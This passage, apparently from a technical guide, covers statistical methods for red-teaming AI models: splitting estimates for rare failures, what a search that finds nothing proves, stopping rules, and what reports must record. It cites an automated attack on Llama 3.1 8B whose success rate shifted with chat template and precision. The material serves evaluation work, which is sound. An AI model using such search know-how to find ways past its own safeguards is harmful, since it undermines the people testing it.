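**Rising severity thresholds** can be used to estimate failure rates too low for direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues draw inputs from a stated distribution, keep those with the most severe results, and generate more inputs from the same distribution whose results are at least as severe. They repeat this until they reach the target severity, then multiply the shares kept. If two steps each keep 10% of their inputs, and 30% of the last set reaches the target, the estimated rate is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.3\%$. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. They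 tested it on overlong and repetitive answers, using artificially generated prompts, and say the results do not estimate rates in real use.

### What an empty search shows

Suppose all 300 random runs and all 1,100 search runs pass. The random runs bound the failure rate at about 1%. Another 1,100 passing random runs would lower the bound to 0.2%, but the search runs do not, because their inputs were not chosen at random. If 0.8% of the pool fails and all those inputs concern one topic, the random sample has a 9% chance of missing them all. The surrogate may then predict low scores for the topic, and the search may never test it.

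A search that finds no failures is better evidence if the team knows that its method can find them. The team could check this by running the same search on a copy of the target trained to fail on 20 known inputs. If the search finds 18 of them, it would probably have found similar failures in the real target. The test provides little evidence about whether the search would find other kinds of failures.

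Software testers face the same problem when a long series of automatic tests finds no crash. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next test will discover something new. For random tests, a standard estimate is the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Three such kinds in 300 tests would give an estimated 1% chance that the next test shows a new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that such statistics assume independent tests, an assumption that adaptive searches break. It suggests borrowing corrections from ecology, where researchers searching for species face a similar bias.

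### When to stop

Most searches stop after a fixed budget. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, criticise this because it can waste evaluations and does not show how close the search is to the best input. Stopping when EI becomes small is a common alternative, but it has no guarantee either. Their rule stops the search once an upper bound on the gap between the latest input's true score and the maximum falls below a chosen tolerance. It assumes that the true function is a draw from the surrogate's Gaussian process and that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance at every input.

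Such rules suit a search for one maximum. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also accounts for the cost of each evaluation, but leaves noisy scores and batches to later work. For a team looking for many failures, a rule based on how many new kinds of failure it is finding is more useful. For example, the team could end the search after two batches in a row find no new group of failures, and use the remaining evaluations for fresh runs. If each test still had a 3% chance of finding a new group, one batch of 100 would find none 5% of the time, and two in a row would find none only 0.2% of the time. An empty first batch may only mean that the search is stuck, so the second should test inputs far from any tested so far.

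*Bellman Language Models* (2026) also applies the $3/n$ bound when collecting conversations with AI agents. If a 2% chance that a new conversation contains something unseen is acceptable, collection stops after 150 conversations with nothing new. The paper notes that the 95% confidence level is only approximate if the rule is checked after every conversation, and that the count must restart if the mix of tasks changes. An adaptive search changes its mix of inputs every round, so the rule can guide how the search budget is used but cannot bound the failure rate.

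### What a report must state

Small differences in set-up can change the results considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, numerical precision and filtering of special tokens. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and without a system prompt it fell to 47%. For others to repeat a search, the report needs to give:

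- the target's exact version, system prompt, chat template, numerical precision, sampling settings and limit on answer length, with the dates of the runs
- the source and size of the pool, and any filtering
- the written rule for a failure, the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates on this target's outputs
- the embedding, kernel, noise model, acquisition function, incumbent, batch rule and random seeds
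- the number of evaluations in each stage, including runs that crashed, and the stopping rule
- every search the team ran, including those it abandoned
- the fresh runs, failures and interval for each reported input
- the failure rate from the random sample, kept separate from the search's success rate

Wei and colleagues also report how often failures recur in independent trials, and estimate false positives by having experts check outputs from several categories. If some inputs are too dangerous to publish, the team can still release all the counts and settings.

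Another team using the same settings will not find exactly the same failures, because one different output early in the search changes every later choice. The team should run the search several times and compare the number of failure groups and their confirmed failure rates, rather than the lists of inputs.
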